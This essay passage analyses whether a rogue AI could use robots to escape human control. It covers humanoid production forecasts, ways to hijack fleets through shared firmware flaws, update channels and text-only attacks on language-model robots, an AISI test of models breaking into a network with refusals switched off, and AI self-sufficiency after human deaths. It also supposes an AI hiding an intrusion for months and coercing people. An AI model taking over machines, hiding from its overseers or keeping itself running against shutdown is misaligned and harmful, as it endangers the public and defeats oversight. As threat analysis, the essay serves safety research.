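Tesla has the most ambitious plan to make humanoids like cars, so its record is a useful check on forecasts of rapid growth. It fell far short of its target for 2025. It did start production in 2026 as planned, and its later targets are not yet due:

| Date | Target or forecast | What Tesla had done |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots that year | Shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 |
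| Mid-2026 | Start production later in the year | Built a few dozen a week in small batches |
| September 2026 | Over 1,000 a week by the end of the year | Built several hundred a week in August |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week, in a year or longer | Announced an "Early Ramp" |
| December 2026 | Production at scale around late 2027 | Gave no number of robots |

In January 2026, Musk admitted that none of the robots were doing useful work, according to Electrek. The weekly figures for 2026 come from The Information, as relayed by Lambert (2026) in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla has not confirmed them. Its October update gave no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). As of December, its latest report still showed a dash for Optimus production capacity, according to Hale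 (2026) in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*.

Reports from late 2026 seem to conflict partly because "production" can mean several things. Tesla has started production in the sense that it has installed most of a line for a million robots a year and is making some robots on it. It keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection, while those in its factories do specific tasks under supervision. But the current model is not the one Tesla plans to sell, and outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027.

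Lambert says Tesla slowed down because the robots' hands were fragile and suppliers could not keep up the quality of their parts. Earlier in the year, Musk had warned investors that there was "no supply chain" for Optimus and that growth would be slow at first because many parts were new (Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter). If Optimus used the same mix of parts as Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid, the million-robot line would need twice as many reducers as the limit allows. Tesla makes many parts itself, so it would have to expand that production too.

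Tesla would have to double its output about every two and a half months to go from 300 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 a week in late 2027. American fighter production in the Second World War doubled only about every eight months, though a single new factory can increase output faster than a whole industry.

Like Tesla, the Chinese company UBTECH has a demanding target. It raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots to 5,000, after delivering about 1,000 humanoids of all types in the first half of the year.

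### The case for very fast growth

Todd argues that the world's car factories could switch to robots, as American car companies switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, this is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half of the capacity is lost in the conversion, the factories could make

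135 billion ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this up to a billion and thinks factories might reach that level within five years. The calculation treats a kilogram of car as equivalent to a kilogram of robot, but a car has far fewer precise joints than a humanoid. A billion robots would need six billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current output. One reader replied that suppliers and calibration usually limit production more than factory space does, and expected the change to take 20 years.

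Tesla's experience supports the reader's view more than Todd's. Tesla stopped making two car models in May 2026, and by August it was reportedly building several hundred robots a week in the space where it had made them. But it expects to need at least another year to reach full output because it is still changing the hands and other parts.

Todd also expects robots to become much cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time production doubled. If humanoids followed the same curve, ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The rate varies between industries. Davidson and Hadshar find that most industries need between one and five doublings to halve their costs, while solar needs about three.

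Lower prices increase demand for robots only if the robots last long enough to pay for themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could do so in six weeks if it worked around the clock at human speed and replaced people who cost $30 an hour, since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of their work. At one third of human speed and 12 hours a day, the robot would need 250 days to do the same work. A robot that wore out after a month would not pay for itself in either case.

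Denain and Rivière use history to estimate how fast production could grow if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They expect companies to be making about 200,000 a year by then, and the latest shipments are consistent with this. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Production that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year.
2. In the most comparable wartime cases, sudden demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year.
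3. Over three years, 200,000 becomes 200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million or 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million.

They then lower the result, because building new factories and reducer plants would take up much of the first year. They consider it clearly achievable to be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible to be making 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. IDC forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030, but its forecast does not assume a sudden leap in what robots can do.

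*The AI industrial explosion part 2* gets larger numbers from an economic model. The model starts when AI and robots can replace all human labour, divides the US economy into 71 sectors and calculates how quickly each could expand if investors put as much as possible into growth. At $30,000 per robot, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years. These robots would cost $600 billion in total, about 2% of annual US GDP, so energy and raw materials limit growth much more than robots do.

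The model is better evidence that the world could afford millions of robots than that it could make them on this schedule. Each sector in the model covers many kinds of machine, so a shortage of one type of gear does not show up. The model also assumes that companies already know how to build robots that can do all the necessary work. It gives less support to converting existing factories. Reusing old buildings and equipment speeds up growth by a few months at most, because most existing buildings and equipment are homes and shops or are already being used to make things people need.

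### Lee's case for 10 to 20 years

In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair (Cotra and Lee). He doesn't think such a prototype exists yet.

Lee's main example is the small wheeled delivery robots made by the company Starship, which are much simpler than humanoids. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where they were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would probably soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still uncommon in most places. Lee isn't sure why, but suggests that the company had to make them more reliable, still needed people to maintain them, and earned little from each delivery. Waymo's self-driving cars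 also work, but it will take years to replace most taxi drivers with them.

Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling each year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable once it has started to grow, but said that repair costs do not. He compared them to the last errors in Waymo's software, which took years longer to fix than people expected.

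Lee also doubts that companies will want humanoids for most jobs. A simpler robot can often do 90% of a task more cheaply if a person brings it the parts. Simpler robots would help a rogue AI less than humanoids would, because the factory would still stop when the people left.

The two sides disagree less about growth rates than their forecasts suggest. Counterpoint forecasts production of 50,000 humanoids in 2026, which would have to double 11 times to reach 100 million a year. That would take 11 years at one doubling a year, which is within Lee's range, or about eight years at one doubling every nine months. Todd himself calculates that if companies could not convert car factories, production would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion by doubling annually. The two sides disagree more about when a good enough robot will exist and whether ordinary growth rates will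 apply once it does.

Lee said he would change his mind and think humanoids could replace people relatively soon if their numbers took off, even if the robots were "not amazing". Depending on the count, shipments in the first half of 2026 were roughly four or five times as high as a year earlier, which looks like the start of such a trend. But Lee had in mind cheap, reliable robots that do useful work, and most of the robots sold in 2026 are used for performances, data collection or research. Sales to factories and the number of months between repairs would be better tests than total shipments.

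None of these historical comparisons involves a highly capable AI running production. Todd guesses that a superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times as fast, and robots that helped build more robots would speed it up further. Such an AI could probably design better gears and hands, plan factories in detail and coordinate thousands of suppliers. Durability tests would be harder to shorten. Running 1,000 joints for a month adds up to 83 years of use but may not reveal a fault that appears only after a single joint has run for a year. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but a joint may then fail differently than it would in normal use.

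## Taking over robots already in use

A rogue AI that could take control of robots already in use would not have to wait for new ones to be built. Vermeer and colleagues say millions are in use, including self-driving vehicles, drones and machines in homes and businesses, and warn that they might be "a software update away" from hostile control. The warning is mainly about future robots and an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but researchers have already found ways to control other people's robots remotely.

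### Robots as insider threats

An insider threat is usually a person who misuses the access that an organisation has given them. Vermeer and colleagues apply the idea to robots. A cleaning robot in an office is already past the locked doors, so whoever takes control of it is inside the building too. They leave out robots that a hostile state builds for its own army, and sort the possible harms by attacker:

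| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

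Vermeer and colleagues' table has no row for a rogue AI, but in the text they group it with states, as an attacker that could coordinate robots on a large scale. That seems right for coordination, but a state also has soldiers, territory and stocks of weapons, which a newly escaped AI would lack.

Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's fuel tanks, while self-driving vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk, and the attack disrupts a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow because people would no longer trust the robots that had taken over much of the repair work, and too few trained workers might be left to replace them.

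The blocked roads are the most believable part of this example, since a vehicle's bulk is enough to block a road. The explosives are harder to explain, because the AI would still need human helpers, or robots with much better hands, to obtain and load them.

### Reaching many robots at once

To take over many robots, a rogue AI would need a network connection to them, a flaw or update channel that many of them share, a model that can control their bodies, and enough time before their owners cut the power.

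The first condition is often easy to meet. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a database that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched in December to list published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, attackers could use 79% over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The group confirmed fixes for only half of the 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of those in AI software. It judged that about a third of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

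These are percentages of known flaws, not of robots, so they don't show how many machines an attacker could control. To use a flaw that requires the attacker to be nearby, an AI on a distant server would first have to control a device within radio range of the robot.

A weakness in a manufacturer's cloud service can expose far more machines. In 2026, a researcher found that Shark's robot vacuum cleaners could send commands to one another. In one day, on one regional network, he saw about 674,000 vacuums give the kind of reply linked to the command feature. He tested the flaw only on two vacuums he had bought, and the company fixed it in July.

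In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* reported a similar problem with talking toys. A researcher changed what a reporter's toy said, and he believed an attacker could do the same to the whole fleet at once. The largest fleets exposed so far have been vacuum cleaners and toys, which are among the least dangerous robots because they can spy on a family or frighten a child but have little physical force.

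### Shared software and updates

A single flaw can affect several kinds of robot made by Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's list of flaws, all of the company's models use firmware (the basic software built into a device) derived from the same code. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that a flaw researchers published in September 2025 let an attacker take complete control of two models of robot dog and two of humanoid. A compromised robot could also compromise others nearby without any action by their owners.

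In August 2026, another researcher published a different way to take full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid. He said the attack could also spread between robots, but he had tested this only on two robots in one room. Unitree has since released new firmware that reportedly blocks it. Some weaknesses give attackers less control. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that an apparent backdoor in an older Unitree robot dog let outsiders watch customers around the world.

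Update channels matter even more, because they reach every connected robot of a model and the robots are designed to accept what they receive. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from a group that publishes security flaws, describes a weakness in the protection of Unitree's update files. An attacker who also took over the update process could change robots in the field at will. Police and military users in America and Europe have some of these robots. But a manufacturer can use the same kind of channel to repair a fleet quickly. Shark fixed its flaw in the cloud without owners having to install anything.

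Robots that run on language models may not need to be hacked to be taken over. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which Barez and his colleagues used only text to make AI-controlled robots do hazardous things. In one, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

### Using the bodies before the power goes off

How much skill the AI needs depends on the machine. A self-driving car already contains software that can drive, so the AI might only have to send it a destination. But the car would still brake for pedestrians, so to make it hit someone, the AI would have to replace the braking software or feed it false data. A humanoid robot may have no program for the job the AI wants done. An update could install one, but general models are still unreliable at precise movements, and an update can't overcome hardware limits such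 as weak fingers.

A rough calculation shows how the conditions combine. If a company has sold *N* robots, and *c* is the share that are connected, *f* the share of those that have the flaw, and *u* the share of those with suitable bodies, the AI can use

*N* × *c* × *f* × *u*

of them. Suppose the company has sold 10,000 humanoids, of which 60% are connected. If 70% of those have the flaw and half of the remainder are strong enough, the AI gets 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 2,100 robots.

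With five-hour batteries and no access to chargers, those robots could work for a total of 10,500 hours. If their owners switched off half of the remaining robots every hour, the total would fall to about 2,900 hours. At one third of human speed, the robots would do about 120 eight-hour shifts of human work, which is far too little to build a factory or keep a data centre running for long. An attack could do its worst damage in the first ten minutes, before most owners knew anything was wrong. Hijacked robots would therefore add more to severity than to persistence, unless the AI could also protect their electricity supply.

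The AI could gain time by hiding. If it took control in January and let the robots keep working normally until June, the owners would have no reason to switch them off. It could use those months to reach more machines and learn where each one was. The longer it waited, though, the more chances the manufacturer would have to find the intrusion or fix the flaw by accident in a routine update.

### What the test of a simulated network implies

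Some companies protect their robots much better than toy makers do. Whether an AI could get past stronger defences depends partly on its hacking ability, and AIs' hacking ability rose sharply in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, and the designers had not planted a way in. In April, the best result had been one model's success against a small, weakly defended network.

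*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes AI models attacking the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The models could connect to the network but had no passwords, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the lower price, an attacker could attempt 100 similar break-ins for about $17,000.

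The test had several features that helped the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was responding to signs of an attack.
- One of the usual Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI had intended.

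Human defenders might have made a large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of evasion tests, hardly better than its predecessor. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber risk, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

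The finding matters for robots mainly because a manufacturer's engineers prepare software updates on a company network, and an AI that controlled that network might be able to alter them. AISI did not test this, as its simulated network contained no robots. Administrative control of office computers does not automatically let anyone approve an update or send it to a fleet. The simulated network also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

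The finding probably matters most for well-protected fleets, such as self-driving cars. Individual researchers found the flaws in vacuum cleaners and toys, so an attacker would not have needed the strongest AI models to take those over. AI can help defenders too. Anthropic's Claude recently found 11 of 21 known flaws in a collection of software without hints, along with new ones that developers are now fixing. Robot owners benefit only if the manufacturer looks for flaws this way and fixes them.

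### Which machines would add most

Companies make millions of robot vacuum cleaners and drones a year, but only tens of thousands of humanoids, which are more useful to an attacker.

| Machine | What an AI could gain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | Collisions, blocked roads, transport of supplies | Need passable roads and cannot handle objects |
| Drones | Access over fences, surveillance, crashes | Short flights and small loads |
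| Warehouse robots | Disrupted or redirected deliveries | Rarely leave their work areas |
| Automated laboratories | Skilled work without a deceived technician | Need materials, and people to load them |
| Humanoids | Many different jobs in buildings made for people | Weak hands, short battery life, small numbers |
| Military systems | Weapons or sensors made for war | Military security and restricted access |

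Vehicles stand out as a means of direct violence because they are heavy and fast. A two-tonne van at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 250 times as much as the falling humanoid in the earlier example. Vehicles could also carry fuel and spare parts for an AI trying to keep other machines running. Vermeer and colleagues note that a large drone could do damage just by crashing into a crowd or a vulnerable site, but most drones are much lighter than a van.

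Warehouse robots are strong, but an arm fixed in place can injure only people within its reach. An AI could do more harm by disrupting shipments. If it stopped the robots in a medical warehouse, hospitals could run short of supplies.

An automated laboratory might add more to the severity of the harm than any other single installation. It could do the work of some of the skilled people an AI would otherwise have to deceive, such as those needed to make the weapon in Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of the safety organisation Convergent Robotics, worry about a laboratory system that makes and releases hazardous compounds, by accident or on command. But a laboratory can work only with the instruments and materials it has, and staff and suppliers who check what it orders and produces would have several chances to notice something wrong.

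Military machines may already carry weapons, and some are less secure than one would expect. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. In one version of its control software, researchers found flaws that let an outsider on the local network watch through its cameras, steer it and prevent the real operator from regaining control. As of early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported no fix. Because the flaws required access to a network around the robot, a distant AI could not have used them on every Vision 60 at once. Hijacked military drones that can fly without a radio link would also be harder to stop, because jamming would not work on them.

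### Why fleets are hard to switch off

A hijacked robot eventually runs out of power unless it can reach a charger. Owners can cut off the chargers, remove batteries or press an emergency stop. The stop has to work independently of the software that the AI controls. An outsider could send the Vision 60's emergency stop command, so at least that remote command was not independent. Barez recommends a physical brake that works when the AI fails, and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Both would also protect people from ordinary errors.

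Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet of robots may require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how quickly anyone can intervene. A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but a fleet of 10,000 robots could be spread across as many buildings. A robot with good enough hands might also remove the safety devices from itself or another robot.

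A permanent connection would let the manufacturer stop every robot remotely, but Alt and colleagues warn that such connections also create security and privacy risks. An attacker who gained control of the shutdown command could cause harm just by using it. For example, stopping thousands of cars in traffic would block ambulances. An offline robot avoids this danger and is much harder to hijack from a distance. But if an AI had already altered its software, perhaps during an update, nobody could repair or stop it remotely.

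Owners may also hesitate to turn their machines off. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports an industrial cybersecurity survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A company that cannot work without its machines has a strong reason to leave them on while it investigates, particularly if only a few are behaving strangely. Alt and colleagues expect this dependence to grow, because people lose the practical skill to do a job after machines take it over.

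Varied hardware would limit how far one attack could spread. If ten manufacturers with separate software each supplied a tenth of a city's delivery robots, a flaw in one system would affect only a tenth of them. The humanoid market is much less varied, because two companies dominate it. Vermeer and colleagues worry about Chinese dominance because the Chinese government might exploit it. For a rogue AI, the manufacturers' nationality would matter less than how many robots shared the same software. Even ten brands could share a weakness if they all used the same cloud service or robot model.

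### Safeguards and what they cost

Vermeer and colleagues want manufacturers to design robots for safety first, then protect them against tampering and hacking, with laws to enforce both. They offer a list of possible rules, including these:

- *Separate general AI from control.* Ban general AI from the software that moves a robot, and require a person to approve any such software that an AI writes or downloads.
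- *Restrict connections.* Let robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station.
- *Limit force.* Cap a robot's speed, range of motion and turning force where its job allows.
- *Keep robots away from dangerous sites.* Fit receivers that respond to warning signals from places such as oil refineries.
- *Require safe shutdown.* Make a malfunctioning robot avoid people first, then important infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to wait for repair.

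The last rule is more complicated than an off switch because some machines cannot stop safely, such as a drone flying over a crowd. The update rule would prevent an attacker from changing a robot's software while it was working, but not from sending a harmful update through the manufacturer's own system. An AI that had replaced a robot's software could also ignore warning signals and shutdown commands, unless separate hardware enforced them.

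Specialised design can limit the harm a robot does even after an attacker takes control of it. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires, and that manufacturers should have to justify any others. A hacked vacuum cleaner without arms cannot open a gas valve, however intelligent the AI controlling it. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a general AI, and suggest banning these from some sensitive places or regulating them closely. Limiting the onboard computer would help mainly after people had cut the robot's connection, since before that the AI could control it from a server. Even then, small AI models that can control a robot on modest hardware would weaken the protection.

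The same combination of abilities also makes a robot valuable. Vermeer and colleagues admit that nearly all, if not all, broad restrictions would put economic competitiveness at risk. They therefore prefer rules that depend on the setting. A cleaning robot, for example, might be allowed in most offices but not in a military command centre. The cost of these rules would vary between jobs. If Timothy B. Lee is right that simpler machines can often do most of a task more cheaply, many companies would choose specialised robots anyway. The rules would be most expensive in homes and hospitals, where one robot may need to do many different things.

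Enforcement would be difficult as well. A manufacturer could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check millions of machines. Perlo and colleagues found that American, EU and British rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not adequately cover highly autonomous robots that keep learning, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification. A certificate would describe the software that inspectors tested, so each major update might need a new test. Retesting would delay harmful updates, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless regulators found a way to approve those fixes faster.

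## Whether robots could keep an AI running without people

An AI's servers need electricity, as do any robots it hijacks. If the AI killed the people who run the power stations and make the chips, it would soon stop working unless machines could take over their work.

This dependence limits how severe a loss of control could be. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND describes how his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that, to succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and be able to keep running without human support. The last requirement matters because the initial attack would leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and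 the AI would have to keep running while it dealt with communities that had isolated themselves.

An AI that depended on people could still do enormous harm. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while people continued to do key physical jobs for them. But those people might end the systems' control by refusing to work, which would not be possible if robots had taken over their jobs.

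### What self-sufficiency means

In a January 2026 post, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. The population includes the chips that run the AI systems, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry.

Such a population would have to repair its power supply and buildings and eventually replace them. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations to run them. Over longer periods it would also have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from its own factories and geomagnetic storms.

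An AI would need both the skills and the robots to keep itself running without people. It might know exactly how to run a power station and still shut down after people died, because nobody had built the robots to do the work. Cotra expects the gap between having the skills and having the robots to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would hurry to automate their own operations.

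Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three milestones for the automation of any sector:

- *Adequacy:* without people, the machines could still produce something, however slowly.
- *Parity:* removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people.
- *Supremacy:* removing the people would increase the sector's productivity.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people to run the machines, there would be no harvest. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can now only make the computer play worse.

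Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough actuators. If she is right, the shortage of data for training robots would end before the shortage of robots.

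Self-sufficiency requires somewhat more than adequacy in AI production. Suppose 5% of an AI's chips fail each year and its robots can make enough new ones to replace 2% of the total. The industry has reached adequacy, but the stock of chips shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years. The AI becomes self-sufficient only when it can make chips, robots, transformers and pumps faster than it loses them.

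### How many people an AI needs now

In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but nobody has worked out the real figure (Cotra and Lee). She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

A rogue AI could not secretly coerce tens of millions of people. But if it needed only thousands or hundreds to keep running, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. The AI could then survive a disaster that killed almost everyone else.

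Robots would have to do nearly all of the work before the number fell that far. Suppose that AI systems currently need 30 million people:

| Share of the work that robots do | People the AI still needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Even these figures may be too low, because the remaining work would be scattered. Lee points out that if an AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots cannot. If 100,000 sites each needed a person for one hour a day, the work would add up to 12,500 full-time jobs, but the AI would need far more people than that if the sites were too far apart for anyone to cover several of them.

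Lee does not think thousands of people could be enough, even with millions of robots. He is unsure whether it would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people. He expects AI to be able to run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace those people.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years and could happen much sooner. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

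The disagreement is partly about how long it will take to make robots durable and numerous enough, and partly about *tacit knowledge*, the skills that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know details that others would have to rediscover, for example which settings stop a particular machine from producing a particular fault. An AI that lost those workers would have the same problem.

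Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work while the experts are still there, because it is profitable. She adds that more intelligent systems will be better at working things out for themselves, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Her replies are strongest if companies automate the factories before the AI loses its human workers. An AI that lost them suddenly would have to learn by experiment, and it could keep running through a year of failed experiments only if it had enough spare chips.

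It is also unclear how strong the incentive to automate chip factories is. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, argued that it must be strong, because a shortage of trained staff already makes it hard to build more factories in America. Lee replied that the factories have probably automated most routine tasks already. He suggested that the remaining workers may be there to fix machines when something unusual happens, and that replacing them might not produce many more chips. He added that he does not know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

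Lee thinks most companies will stop once they have automated 95% to 99% of a job, because he expects simpler robots with human helpers to stay cheaper than humanoids. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest. She compares this to computing, where programmers automated easy tasks such as arithmetic one at a time, but AI models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

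Lee's argument is a stronger objection to AI self-sufficiency than to economic growth. A company that has automated 99% of a job has already saved nearly all the wages, so it may gain little by automating the rest. An AI without people would need the whole job automated. Companies might therefore automate most of the work such an AI would need but have no commercial reason to finish.

Human bodies may also have advantages that ordinary machines cannot copy. Lee says that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but that engineers are far from building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks replacing the human body might require a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop.

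Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead direct people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If this technology arrived early, the AI might not need an industry of robots. She admits this possibility makes the forecast hard to test, because no one could foresee it from progress in humanoid robots.

Cotra says she would expect a later date if robots were not taking over more of the work in chip and power production within the next few years. Lee says he would be more confident in his view if robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, since that would suggest they were keeping people for the last few per cent of the work. He also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

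### Which jobs need a body

The debate relies on a few examples, such as mines and telephone poles. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, takes a more systematic approach, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also run an industry if it had suitable machines. The series of essays behind his article, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), works out what that industry would contain and how fast it could grow. A later essay in the series breaks down the work into tasks:

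1. It starts with *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore goes into each dollar of aluminium.
2. It replaces human labour in these tables with robots and computer chips, and calculates the mix of industries that could make more of everything in the system, including more robots and chips.
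3. It uses employment data to find out which occupations those industries need. Waiters, teachers and doctors drop out, and most of the jobs that remain are in heavy industry.
4. It divides each occupation into activities, using a government database called O*NET, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.

The mix of industries is very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The tasks fall into four groups:

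| Type of task | Share of labour | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work that is no longer necessary | About 53% | Software, or nothing |
| Operating machines such as cranes | 6% | Sensors and a connection to the controls |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Moving around and working by hand | 33% | Robots |

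About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all labour, is maintenance and repair. The essay treats repairs as especially hard because every breakdown is different and the broken part may be in a cramped place.

The essay concludes that a few per cent of the tasks would be beyond today's machines, even with human-level AI in control. That figure is a guess. Most of these tasks are done by feel or involve loose cables. For example, machines can already cut, strip and crimp the wires for a car or an aircraft, but people still arrange them almost entirely by hand. The essay does not grade building tasks one by one, but relies on a general judgement that they are coarse and heavy.

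### What the analysis assumes about AI

The analysis assumes an AI that can do essentially all remote work as well as a competent person. Binder writes that current systems are "not close" to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. The table therefore shows which jobs would still need a body if such an AI existed, not that today's AI could do the other 67% of the work.

Even the manual third of the work depends on intelligence. The essay counts diagnosing a fault as thinking, which a human-level AI could do by definition, so the robot only has to reach the part and fix it. The analysis also assumes that an AI this good at remote work could learn precise movements. If learning them required huge amounts of robot data, an AI could do all of an industry's office work and still be unable to maintain its machines.

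The percentages also measure working time, which is a poor guide to how much the industry depends on a task. A single part that robots could not replace might eventually stop a whole power station.

Binder answers this for an economy that still includes people. If people have to do one task in 20, workers replaced by robots can move into the remaining jobs. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This is a good argument that a few tasks robots cannot do would not prevent a boom. It does not help an AI that has lost its human workers, because one task in 20 would go undone. An economy could therefore grow extremely fast for years and still stop if its people died.

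### How fast machines could copy themselves

An *industrial explosion* is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar say that no individual robot has to copy itself. A large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole set could reproduce itself. They measure the speed of this process by its doubling time, which they estimate in two ways.

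One estimate compares the value of existing factories and equipment with what they produce. If *K* is the value of the capital and *Y* is its yearly output, and all the output goes into new capital, the capital takes roughly

*K* ÷ *Y*

years to produce its own value again. For American manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar use $5.4 for *K* and $2.6 for *Y*, which gives about two years. Their note labels both figures as billions and, in a summary table, prints the ratio upside down. Both figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official statistics, lists $5,464 billion of manufacturing capital for 2022, and NIST's *U.S. Production* puts manufacturing output at $2.9 trillion in 2025. The mistake does not change the result, because it affects both numbers equally.

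Two years is still only a rough figure. New factories would start producing before the two years were over, and with continuous reinvestment the doubling time would fall to

ln 2 × 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years.

But manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and roads that belong to other sectors, and some of their output would have to replace worn-out machines. Both would lengthen the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could shorten it by a factor of two to four, and their overall estimate is about a year or less.

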